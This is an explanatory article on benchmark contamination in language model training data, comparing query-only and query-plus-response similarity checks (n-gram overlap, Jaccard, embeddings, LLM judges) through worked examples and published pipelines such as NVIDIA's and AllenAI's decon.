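# Query-only and query-response similarity as measures of benchmark contamination

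## What is benchmark contamination, and which parts of a test item can leak?

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and outsiders use them to judge what a model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI institutes, calls a single question or problem a test item. The guide lists contamination among the things to check before choosing a benchmark, since a model trained on the items may score higher than it would on unseen ones.

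The training corpus is the text a model learns from. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, most of that text comes from the web. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, makes up over 80% of the training data of GPT-3 and LLaMA. Later phases use smaller collections: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, which pair prompts with replies to imitate, and reinforcement learning (RL) data, which pair prompts with a way to check the model's own attempts. Test items can enter these collections unintentionally. Many benchmark designers take their material from the web, and others upload the finished test set to a public site, where a crawler may pick it up.

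A benchmark score should measure a model's ability on questions it has not seen. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam-style benchmark MMLU, warns that a model which has memorised the exact question and answer will reach a higher accuracy than its true ability warrants. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) add in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that people will prefer the contaminated model to its rivals, and that researchers who test hypotheses with it may publish wrong conclusions and discard right ones.

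*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from pre-training) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test sets, including the answers. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One recited problem kept the misspelling "examble" from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% and 0%, respectively. When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55. This scoring is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items unaided.

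That method infers contamination from what a model writes. Where the training data are open to inspection, researchers can compare them with the test items directly, and then they have to decide which part of an item to compare. (An agent that looks up a solution online during the test is a different problem, which the US standards agency NIST keeps apart from contamination of training data.)

### Query and response

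A test item has a query, which poses the task, and a response, which answers it. What counts as the response depends on the kind of task.

| Task | Query | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Question and options | The correct option, as a letter or in words |
| Short-answer mathematics | Problem statement | A final number or expression, sometimes with a worked solution |
| Code | Description of the program to write | A reference program |
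| Translation | Sentence in the source language | A reference translation |
| Open-ended chat | The user's prompt | A chat reply, one of many acceptable ones |

Some of these responses are much easier to search for than others. One MMLU item that Li and colleagues use as an example asks what flaw critics saw in Anderson's ACT theory, and the answer key reads "B". Searching for the letter is useless, but the text of that option, "untestable and thus, of uncertain scientific value", is distinctive enough to find. Similarly, a worked solution to a math problem is close to unique, while a final answer of 18 appears on millions of unrelated pages.

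Code and translation have the opposite problem, because many different responses are correct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted a HumanEval item as leaked only if the reference program appeared word for word, so a different program that passed the same tests did not count. Open-ended chat may have no reference response. NAAIMES says that such evaluations allow many correct replies and that graders often use a rubric, a written list of what a reply must contain to earn each score.

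Leaked rubrics and hidden tests can also compromise an item, although they are strictly neither query nor response. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Searching only for the task description would not show whether the grading rules had leaked with it.

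### Four ways to leak

A query or its response can appear in the training data without the other, as when someone posts an exam paper without the answer key. If both appear, the leak is paired when they are in the same document and unpaired when they are in separate documents.

Paired leaks, in which a question appears with its answer, seem to be common on the web. Li and colleagues searched for the items of six multiple-choice benchmarks on web pages that Common Crawl had indexed, and flagged 4,077 of 13,987 MMLU items. For 678 of these (4.8% of the benchmark) the matching page had only the question, and for 3,399 (24.3%) it had the question and the answer. Paired leaks also outnumbered question-only leaks in the other five benchmarks. These counts probably overstate the share of leaks that are paired, because the search string included the correct answer, and a page with both parts would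 match it better than a page with only the question.

A response can remain in the data after cleaning has removed its question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that such cleaning may leave behind solution fragments and discussion threads that can still point a model to the answer.

Unpaired leaks are the hardest to document. The nearest case comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. An overlap check flagged 25% of a German–English translation test, but inspection found no sentence next to its translation in any of the flagged examples. The matches were in one language only, mostly snippets of news. The paper does not report whether the other half of any pair appeared elsewhere in the corpus. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives a similarly ambiguous count for PIQA, a test of everyday physical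 reasoning in which each item has a goal and a solution. Both parts overlapped with the pre-training data in 93 of 1,838 items, but this count does not show whether they appeared in the same document.

### The search of C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made an early distinction between leaks without the answer, which they called *input contamination*, and leaks with it, which they called *input-and-label contamination*. Input corresponds to the query here, and label to the response. They looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, in C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which contains 365 million web documents and 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot.

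To measure input contamination, they searched C4 for the test sentences of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, treating each component of an item separately. The share found ranged from 1.8% to 53.6%, and both extremes came from QNLI, a task in which a model must judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1.8% of the questions. Part of a query can therefore leak without the rest, and a single contamination rate for the task would hide this.

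To measure input-and-label contamination, they searched for the target text of tasks where the model has to produce text. They found 24.88% of the short summaries in TIFU, a set of Reddit posts, 1.87% of TIFU's longer summaries, and 15.49% of the news summaries in XSum. Despite the name, these figures measure responses alone. The searches left out the document being summarised, so a match shows that the response is in the corpus but does not by itself show that the query is there too. Their test on LAMA, a set of facts with one word blanked out, comes closer to measuring both, because they filled in the missing word and searched for the whole sentence. They found 4.6% of one subset and 5.7% of another.

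They also checked for labelled copies of classification tests. Many of these were on GitHub, so the team took phrases from them, searched the unfiltered Common Crawl snapshot and read the matching pages by hand. None of the pages contained the dataset. Sainz and colleagues later cited the study as showing that C4 contained test splits crawled from GitHub, but this search found none.

Researchers disagree about whether a leaked query without its response counts as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leakage that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. It therefore generally excludes queries leaked alone, and treats training on them as transductive learning, an established practice of training on unlabelled test inputs. It does include responses leaked alone, mainly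 for tasks where the model writes text, because a label such as "positive" is no use to a model without the sentence it belongs to. Dodge and colleagues are more cautious about queries leaked alone. They accept that exposure to unlabelled text from a training set does little harm in classification, but warn that it can make results misleading when a test is meant to show what a model does with few or no examples. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about whether seeing a query without its response helps a model, which experiments can settle.

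### What the data allow

The form of the training data can limit the choice between comparing queries and comparing whole items. A document in C4, for example, is the text from one web address, with no markers to show where a question ends or an answer begins, or whether the page contains either. A researcher can search it for the query, the response, or the two joined into one string, but must guess which passage is the page's response before comparing it with the item's response.

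SFT records hold a prompt and a reply in separate fields, so a check can easily compare the prompt with a test item's query and the reply with its response. RL records often hold a prompt but no reply, because the model writes its own attempts during training. The prompt may come with only a short reference answer or a program that checks the result, which leaves no full solution to compare. Test items can still leak into RL data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the RL data of the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

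### Measures of similarity

Four tools recur in this work, and each can run on the query alone or take in the response as well.

**N-gram overlap** is the share of a test item's runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens that also occur in a training text. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, so if nine of them occur in the corpus, the overlap is 9/13, or 69%. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) describes the rule Google used for its PaLM model, which counts an item as contaminated when the overlap reaches 70%. Under that rule, this question would not count as contaminated.

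**Jaccard similarity** treats each text as a set, usually of words or n-grams, and divides the number of elements the two sets share by the number that occur in either: J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It ranges from 0 when the sets share no elements to 1 when they are identical. Because the denominator includes every element of both texts, a short question scores low against a long web page even when the page contains the full question.

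**Embedding similarity** compares meaning more than wording. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Texts with similar meanings tend to score high even if they share few words, but so do different problems on the same topic.

**A language-model judge** is a language model used to decide whether a test item and a candidate training text match under a written definition. Judging every pair would take too much compute, so researchers usually use embeddings to select candidates first. Spiesberger and colleagues did this, and needed the judge because a high cosine similarity did not guarantee that two texts posed the same problem.

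Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, describe n-gram overlap as a standard tool that is simple and takes little compute. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, note that n-gram methods that pool all of an item's matches can give it a high score from fragments scattered across the corpus. An unpaired leak, where the query matches one document and the response another, can therefore get the same pooled score as a paired leak.

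### Two standards of error

The literature uses two standards for judging whether a contamination measure has flagged a test item correctly. Under the presence standard, a flag is correct if the relevant text is in the training data. Under the effect standard, a flag is correct if the text's presence in the training data can raise the model's score.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on performance rather than by the presence of test data in training. It counts a model as contaminated only if, relative to other models, the model does significantly better on the original benchmark than on a similar reference benchmark, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to individual items, arguing that an adequate metric should identify the items on which the model really has an undue benefit. An item's presence in the training data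 doesn't reliably indicate such a benefit. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted benchmark questions with their answers in pre-training data and found that the effect grew with the number of repetitions and could fade as training continued.

The GPT-3 analysis shows how far the standards can diverge. OpenAI's overlap check flagged more than 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, three reading-comprehension tests in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the passage was in the training data but the question and its answer were not. The flags were therefore right if judged by the passage's presence but, on OpenAI's reasoning, wrong if judged by effect, because the model had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. That reasoning is plausible but went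 largely untested, because so many items were flagged that even measuring the difference on a clean subset was difficult.

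## How does a check on the query alone work?

A query-only check measures how much of a test question appears in a training example and ignores the answer. The usual version counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, built 13,565 practice tasks for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They flagged a task if any 13 consecutive tokens in its description also appeared in a benchmark's task description, and they found no matches. They cite OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, among others, for the 13-token length.

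### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark contains this question:

> A full tank holds 90 litres and leaks 6 litres every hour. If nobody refills the tank, after how many hours will the tank be completely empty?

Its reference solution is:

> The tank loses 6 litres an hour, so its 90 litres run out after 90 ÷ 6 = 15 hours.

The question has 27 words, so it has 20 runs of eight consecutive words. The query score below is the share of those 20 runs that also occur in a training document.

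| Training document | Contents | Shared runs | Query score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Full copy | The question and the solution, word for word | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| (b) Question only | The question, word for word | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| (c) Solution only | The solution, word for word | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| (d) Changed numbers | The same question with 80 and 5 in place of 90 and 6, and the answer 16 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
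| (e) Reworded | "Water drips from a full 90-litre cistern at 6 litres an hour. How long until none is left?", then the original solution | 0 of 20 | 0% |

In (d), the changed numbers are the fifth and ninth words. A run that includes either of them doesn't match, which leaves the 11 runs that start at the tenth word or later.

The full copy and the bare question get the same score, although only the first includes the solution. The reworded document scores zero even though it contains the whole solution. The changed-numbers document scores 55%, but a model that memorised its answer would get the test item wrong.

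### NVIDIA's pipeline

Current pipelines add steps to make up for some of this. NVIDIA describes one in detail in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two open models. The company checked the models' SFT and RL data against 30 benchmarks, partly because developers also use benchmark scores during training to choose which version of a model to keep, so contamination can leave them with a worse model as well as an inflated score.

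The pipeline first normalises each training sample. It keeps only the problem statement, which NVIDIA calls "the part into which a benchmark question could leak". This is the user's turn in SFT data and the prompt in RL data. The pipeline also strips text that recurs across a dataset, such as an instruction about how to format the answer, because otherwise two unrelated problems could match on that text alone.

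Next, the pipeline checks for verbatim overlap between the problem statement and every benchmark question. One signal is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word runs that occur in the sample. The 8-word runs survive more editing, while the 13-word runs are less likely to match by chance. For the changed-numbers problem, the score is 55% with 8-word runs and 40% with 13-word runs. Because the denominator counts only the question's own runs, surrounding text in the sample does not lower the score. This matters for agent data, where NVIDIA found Terminal-Bench task descriptions almost word for word inside longer RL prompts, after setup instructions and with different file paths.

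The other signal is semantic overlap, measured by embedding similarity with a small open model called Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A single vector for a long prompt would blend a copied question with the text around it, so the pipeline cuts both the sample and the question into windows of 512 bytes (about 512 characters of English), starting a new window every 256 bytes. It then takes the highest cosine similarity between any sample window and any question window. Any passage of up to 256 bytes falls entirely within at least one window, so the tank question, at 142 characters, would always fit.

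For each benchmark question, the pipeline shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each signal. A pair reaches the judge only if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or its verbatim overlap is at least 0.5. In the worked example, (a), (b) and (d) would pass on verbatim overlap, while the reworded question would need to pass on its cosine similarity. In (c), the solution would normally be in the model's reply, which the pipeline does not read.

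**The judge.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then compares the two texts, each capped at 8,000 characters by cutting out the middle. Its instructions are to decide whether training on the sample would give a model an unfair advantage on the benchmark question. It writes one sentence of reasoning and picks a label:

| Label | Meaning | Counts as contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The sample repeats the question or its answer with at most minor edits | Yes |
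| Paraphrase | The same specific problem in other words or with irrelevant details changed | Yes |
| Answer leakage | Solving the training problem produces the benchmark answer, for instance as a key step | Yes |
| Method leakage | The same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ | Yes |
| Style overlap | Only the topic, field or format is the same | No |
| No contamination | The texts are unrelated | No |

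The judge also rates severity from 0 (harmless to keep) to 4 (must be removed), and its confidence in that rating. The pipeline removes a sample if any of its pairs gets a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3, regardless of the judge's confidence.

To assign the "answer leakage" label, the judge compares a training problem with a benchmark question, without checking the response, and has to infer whether solving one would give the answer to the other. "Method leakage" fits the changed-numbers problem almost exactly, so the pipeline might remove (d) even though its answer is different. That would be a false positive under the presence standard but might be correct under the effect standard, since practice on 80 and 5 could help with 90 and 6. Whether (d) is removed depends on the severity rating, which is a language model's estimate of an effect that nobody has measured for that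 pair.

### What NVIDIA removed

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, 14,793 from the SFT data and 5,878 from the RL data. That was about 0.09% of the total, which implies roughly 23 million samples overall. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of the matched questions. A quarter of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 had a match, as did about 15% of the items in IFBench (instruction following) and KernelBench (code for graphics chips). The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent ones for agents or experts.

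A small share of the training data can therefore overlap with a large share of a benchmark. The judge rated only about 3% of the pairs it examined as severely contaminated. Removing every pair above the similarity thresholds would have discarded a great deal of data that the judge classed as harmless.

Nobody knows which real training samples are contaminated, so NVIDIA tested the pipeline on artificial cases. It took the questions of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and altered them in 13 ways at four strengths, from stray characters and cropping to translation. It mixed these with unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 unaltered ones. Verbatim overlap alone, at a threshold of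 0.5, caught 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions. Most of the judge's misses were heavily cropped, thinned-out or generalised texts, many of which no longer identified the original question, so the catch rates are probably on the low side. (Failure rates on reworded items get their own section below.)

The single false alarm is limited evidence that a query-only check is reliable, because the unaltered questions posed different problems from the same field, such as a question from MMLU-Pro compared with one from GPQA. None kept the wording of a test item but changed the numbers, as (d) does. A query-only check is most likely to go wrong on questions like that.

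NVIDIA also lists what the pipeline cannot catch. A contaminated sample stays in the data if it is not shortlisted or scores below both thresholds, so some copies of a question may remain if there are very many. The pipeline also cannot detect contamination through shared answers, because it scores only the problem statement.

### Simpler rules

Many developers use no judge. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, built an open set of 1.2 million reasoning examples and discarded any training sample that met either of two conditions. One was a shared run of 13 tokens with a test item. The other was an edit-based score, called Indel similarity, of at least 75%:

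similarity = 100 × LCS(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The changed-numbers question differs from the original in two of 142 characters, so it scores 140/142, or 99%. The reworded question has 90 characters, so it cannot score above 90/142, or 63%.

The denominator is the length of the longer text, so extra text lowers the score. If the sample is the full copy (a), the question and solution together are 279 characters long, so the similarity drops to 142/279, or 51%. The edit-based rule would miss this copy, but the 13-token rule would catch it.

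Guha and colleagues calibrated the rules on 3,092 planted questions from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), and on 3,000 original questions that they wrote themselves. Some of the planted questions were exact copies. Others sat inside a longer request, had synonyms or renamed variables, or had different formatting. The rules missed 12 of the planted questions and threw out 1.4% of the clean ones, about 42 questions. (The paper calls the resulting 99.6% a "true negative rate", but it is the share of planted questions that the rules caught.)

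These are good results for light edits. But questions written from scratch are unlikely to resemble a test item by accident, while real training data contain many textbook problems in standard wording. So the loss of clean data in practice could well be higher than 1.4%.

The false positive rate rose significantly when Guha and colleagues lowered the edit threshold or shortened the n-grams. Short n-grams can match common wording. *SRPO* (2026) searched one of the OpenThoughts datasets for 8-token runs from seven benchmarks and found three, all from MATH-500. On inspection, all three were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

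Developers who do use 8-grams therefore tend to ask for more than one match:

- *MeditronFO* (2026), which covers medical models, treats any shared 8-gram as grounds for a closer look. It then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the sample if the normalised difference is at most 0.5.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops a training conversation if at least half of them occur in it.
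- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) deals with writing prompts, which share a lot of generic language. Unless the match is exact, the two prompts must also have something specific in common, such as a quoted title or a named person. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

### Matching theorem statements

Formal mathematics allows a much stricter rule. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it, so software can reliably separate query from response. They deleted the comments and the proof, replaced the theorem's name with a neutral one, and checked whether the remaining text exactly matched the benchmark's statement. A short statement might match by coincidence, so the automatic rule applied only to statements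 of at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, they required an exact match of the whole statement and at least 12 content tokens. They set approximate matches aside for manual review.

They found 29 of 2,137 evaluation problems in their data, 16 of them from miniF2F, a set of 244 olympiad-style problems. For each match, they removed the entire training example, including the proof and any repeated copies. The removed text made up at most 0.03427% of the 33.7 billion tokens.

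For the tank question, exact matching would find the two copies but not the changed-numbers problem or the reworded one. Discarding the proof makes particular sense in this field because one theorem can have many valid proofs, and the Lean checker accepts them all.

### A looser threshold for test items

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two rules that the AI company Reflection uses for its model Beam. In post-training, the pipeline turns each sample into a set of seven-character runs and computes the Jaccard similarity between sets. Two training samples count as duplicates at 0.95, but the threshold is 0.80 when one of the two is an evaluation item, so that the check also catches copies with more edits. To avoid comparing every pair, the pipeline first computes a short signature for each sample, retrieves samples with similar signatures, and calculates the exact similarity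 only for those. The retrieval step can miss some true matches.

The changed-numbers problem (d) and the original share 117 of their 145 distinct seven-character runs, a similarity of 0.81. This falls between the two thresholds, so Reflection's rule would keep both questions if they were training samples, but would exclude (d) if the original were a test item.

Reflection acknowledges that the method does not assess meaning and can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents. It can miss short questions because the extra text in a longer document lowers the Jaccard similarity. If the sample were the full copy (a), including the solution, its similarity to the question would be only about 0.5, and the check would miss a word-for-word leak. Whether this happens in practice depends on what counts as a sample, and Reflection's description does not separate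 queries from responses.

For pre-training data, where long documents are normal, Reflection instead removes any document that contains at least 30% of an evaluation item's distinct 13-token runs. Like NVIDIA's verbatim overlap, this measure does not account for the document's length. The full copy would score 100% and the changed-numbers problem about 40%, so both would be removed.

### Why developers leave out the response

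The simplest reason to check only the question is that its reply in the training data is often not the one it came with. In their experiments, Guha and colleagues had a model write new responses to every question, even where an answer already existed. They also found that sampling several answers per question could enlarge a dataset by a factor of at least 16. NVIDIA reused the mathematics and science problems from an earlier model and had a newer model, Kimi K3, write new solutions. This process can leave a test question unchanged but replace its reference solution. Checking the question once also covers every reply sampled for it.

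Reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes before its answer, make the comparison even harder. NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. The reference solution to the tank problem has 27 words and 20 eight-word runs. Even if a 5,000-word trace contained all 20, they would make up only 0.4% of its runs, and the Jaccard score would be close to zero. Measuring the share of the solution's runs that appear in the trace would avoid this problem, but a model that solved the problem in its own words might still share none of them.

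Short answers have the opposite problem: "15" does not contain even one 8-gram.

RL prompts often come with no response. For example, NVIDIA's RL data include 2,847 competitive-programming problems, each with a program that tests the model's submission.

These reasons are practical and don't show that the response is unimportant. In SFT, the response may matter more than the prompt. *Rufus-Air* computed the training loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model learned to produce the replies and used the prompts as context. A check on the prompt alone examines text that such a model never learns to write. It can still work well as an index, because a copied test question usually comes with an attempt to answer it. It fails when a solution appears without its question or with a different one, as in (c) and (e).

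Some developers already check more than the prompt. *Rufus-Air* searches every turn of a conversation, including the assistant's, so it can find a test item that appears only in a reply. For competitive-programming data, Reflection uses a language model to help assess whether a training solution would solve a test problem after only mechanical changes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and an optional passage, so a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item.

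## How is the response added to the comparison?

A check that uses both parts of a test item has to turn two comparisons into one verdict. Let *q* be the overlap between a training text and the item's query, and *r* the overlap with its response, each between 0 and 1. There are several ways to combine them:

| Design | Rule for flagging an item |
|---|---|
| Joined text | Join query and response into one text on each side and compare the two texts |
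| Weighted sum | w·q + (1 − w)·r reaches a threshold |
| Both must match | q and r each reach a threshold |
| Either may match | q or r reaches a threshold |
| Judge | A language model or a person reads both parts and decides |

Pipelines first select candidate pairs, and the response can change the verdict only on pairs that pass this step.

### How decon finds candidates

The weighted sum has an unusually detailed public description because the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), which develops the Olmo models, released its decontamination program, decon. An appendix to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm, which is meant to find training text that derives directly from a test item. An encyclopedia article that someone used to write a test question should not count as contamination.

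Decon splits each test item into a question, an answer and a passage. Only the question is compulsory. It then builds an inverted index, a table that lists, for each n-gram, the test items that contain it. Benchmarks are tiny compared with a training corpus, so the index fits in memory, and most n-grams in a training document aren't in it at all. The search has four steps:

1. Decon samples n-grams from the training document and looks them up. When one is in the index, the test items that contain it form the active set.
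2. From that point it moves left and right through the document and looks up each n-gram it meets. Every item in the active set scores either a hit or a miss.
3. An item leaves the active set at its 11th miss. The search stops when the set is empty or the document ends.
4. The result is a cluster: a stretch of the document, together with the distinct n-grams that each candidate item shares with it.

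Because decon allows some misses, it can match text despite small edits. One changed word breaks five consecutive 5-grams, so decon can still match an item with two isolated changes (10 misses) but not three. Some n-grams are so common in test items that a hit on one rarely leads to a real match. When decon hits one of these "hot" n-grams, it continues token by token until it reaches a rarer one or a miss, instead of starting a cluster there.

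In a sample run shown in its public guide, AllenAI's Decon searched 30 gigabytes of web text (5.2 million documents) in under four minutes, including the time to build the index.

### How decon scores them

For each candidate, decon computes the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the cluster, and gives rare n-grams more weight:

O = Σ idf(x) over x ∈ U_t ∩ U_e, divided by Σ idf(y) over y ∈ U_e

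U_t is the set of distinct n-grams in the training segment, and U_e is the set in the test item. The weight idf (inverse document frequency) is higher for n-grams that occur in fewer documents, so a stock phrase such as "find the value of" adds little to the overlap. Changing the numbers in the tank problem leaves 14 of the question's 23 five-word runs intact, an overlap of 61% if all runs have equal weight. If the nine runs containing the changed numbers had twice the weight of the others, the overlap would be 44%.

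Decon then adjusts the overlap for the length L of the match:

- O′ = O if L ≤ 20
- O′ = O × (1 − 0.2 × (L − 20) / (50 − 20)) if 20 < L < 50
- O′ = O × 0.8 if L ≥ 50

According to Ettinger and colleagues, the length factor is meant to require stronger matches for short texts, which carry less information. The printed formula does the opposite, because it leaves the scores of short matches unchanged and cuts those of long matches by up to a fifth. Multiplying the threshold by the factor instead would serve the stated purpose. The setting's name, "perfect_match_decay_start", also suggests that short texts need a perfect match and that the requirement relaxes as length increases.

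If O′ for the question exceeds a minimum, decon looks for the answer and the passage near the cluster. It matches short answers token for token and scores long answers and passages by weighted n-gram overlap. The final score combines the parts with these default weights:

| Parts of the test item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
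| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – |

For an item with a question and an answer, the base score is:

S_base = O_q · W_q,adjusted + O_a · W_a,adjusted

The weights need adjusting because a very short question is weak evidence. Decon computes a confidence C_q from the number of distinct n-grams in the question, N_q:

- C_q = 0.5 + 0.5 × N_q / 20 if N_q < 20
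- C_q = 1 if N_q ≥ 20

The adjusted weight of each part is W_adjusted = W_default · C + W_redistributed, where C is the confidence for that part. This moves weight from low-confidence parts to the others. In one example from the appendix, the question is "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?", the answer is "1889", and there is a short passage about the tower. If each word is one token, the question has only three 5-grams. Its confidence is 0.575, so its weight falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the 0.30 it loses goes to the other parts.

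Finally, a length penalty lowers the scores of short items:

S_final = S_base × scaleFactor(L_total)

L_total is the combined length of all the parts, and the factor is smaller for shorter texts. The factor doesn't apply to a perfect score of 1.0. Ettinger and colleagues don't give the factor's values or a default threshold for the final score.

Because a passage cannot start a cluster, decon also avoids the problem with OpenAI's GPT-3 check, which flagged reading-comprehension tests because of leaked passages alone.

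### When the question matches and the answer does not

AllenAI's guide illustrates decon with a physics question about a lens of focal length 20 cm whose flat face is silvered, so that it acts as a mirror. The test item asks for the type of mirror and its focal length. The answer is "concave f 10 cm", because light crosses the lens twice, which halves the focal length. The guide quotes a training document that contains the question word for word, followed by two options, "convex f 20 cm" and "concave f 20 cm", and then a different question.

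The question overlap is 1. The answer has only four tokens, so decon looks for an exact match. The quoted text has "20" where the answer has "10", so the answer overlap is 0. With the default weights, the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. The guide presents the document as contaminated, but whether decon removes it depends on a threshold the user can change.

Ettinger and colleagues are not entirely consistent about such cases. They write that a strong match on an informative question is enough to call an item contaminated, but also that for items with answers, "contamination requires the answer appears near the question cluster". With the printed weights, a copied question is enough if the threshold is below 0.75. Above that, some of the answer has to match as well.

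A matching answer may be incorrect. Decon's guide to preparing benchmarks, *Evaluation Dataset Management*, says to turn each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate entry, including the wrong ones. Its sample record pairs an MMLU question about the degree of a field extension with the answer "0", marked as incorrect. The MMLU reference set has 63,432 entries, or four for each of 15,858 questions. If "concave f 20 cm" was one of the lens item's options, the document would match that entry perfectly and score 1.0.

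This makes sense under the presence standard, since a wrong option next to the question is good evidence that the text comes from the exam. It is much weaker evidence of an effect on scores. A model trained on the lens passage would have been exposed to two wrong options but not the right one.

### K2-Horizon's threshold

The developers of *K2-Horizon*, a set of six open models released in November 2026, ran decon on their training data with 8-token n-grams for questions instead of the default five. They removed every document with a score of at least 0.85. They list their changes to the program, and the weights are not among them. If the defaults apply, this threshold turns the weighted sum into a rule that both parts must match:

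- With a perfect question match, the answer overlap must be at least (0.85 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.4.
- With a perfect answer match, the question overlap must be at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.8.

A page that contains an MMLU question but none of its options would therefore score 0.75 and stay in the training data. However, Decon may move weight from a very short answer to the question, which would raise that score, and Ettinger and colleagues give a confidence formula only for questions. If an item has no answer in the reference set, a copied question alone can score 1.0.

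The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. They found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches, and GPQA Diamond and both parts of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition had none. These figures exclude two datasets whose cleaning was unfinished, which had another 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents. Contamination was rare in every dataset, with matches in at most 0.026% of its documents.

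About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher. With the default weights, an item that has an answer can score that high only if its answer overlap is at least 0.8. Most of the removed MMLU text therefore probably contained the question together with at least one option.

Each match is a pair of one document and one benchmark item, so the number of matches can differ from the number of leaked questions. If the developers kept decon's format for multiple choice, a page that prints one MMLU question with all four options could count four times, which may explain part of MMLU's share. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has no answer options, but it had 5,218 matches in 966 documents, so many of those documents probably contain several test questions.

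Moving from 5-grams to 8-grams makes chance matches rarer but also makes decon less tolerant of edits. One changed word now causes eight misses, so a second isolated change would take an item past the limit of 11. The right length also depends on the language. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models whose developers also used decon, notes that the cl100k tokenizer splits an Arabic word into 4.17 tokens on average, so an 8-token run covers fewer than two words. The Jais tokenizer needs only 1.86 tokens per word, so the same run covers about four. The developers also merged spelling variants of Arabic letters and removed diacritics before the comparison.

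### IronLLM's second condition

The robotics team of the carmaker Xpeng used a similar score for a small model that runs on robots and in cars. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, indexed the 5-grams of benchmark questions, retrieved training documents that share them, and computed:

sc = 0.75 × stem_idf_overlap + 0.25 × aio

The first term is the rarity-weighted overlap of the question stem, and aio ("answer IDF overlap") is the same measure for the reference answer. Pairs with a retrieval score above 0.3 go on to verification. A pair counts as contaminated if sc ≥ 0.8 or aio ≥ 0.5. The team settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and by hand.

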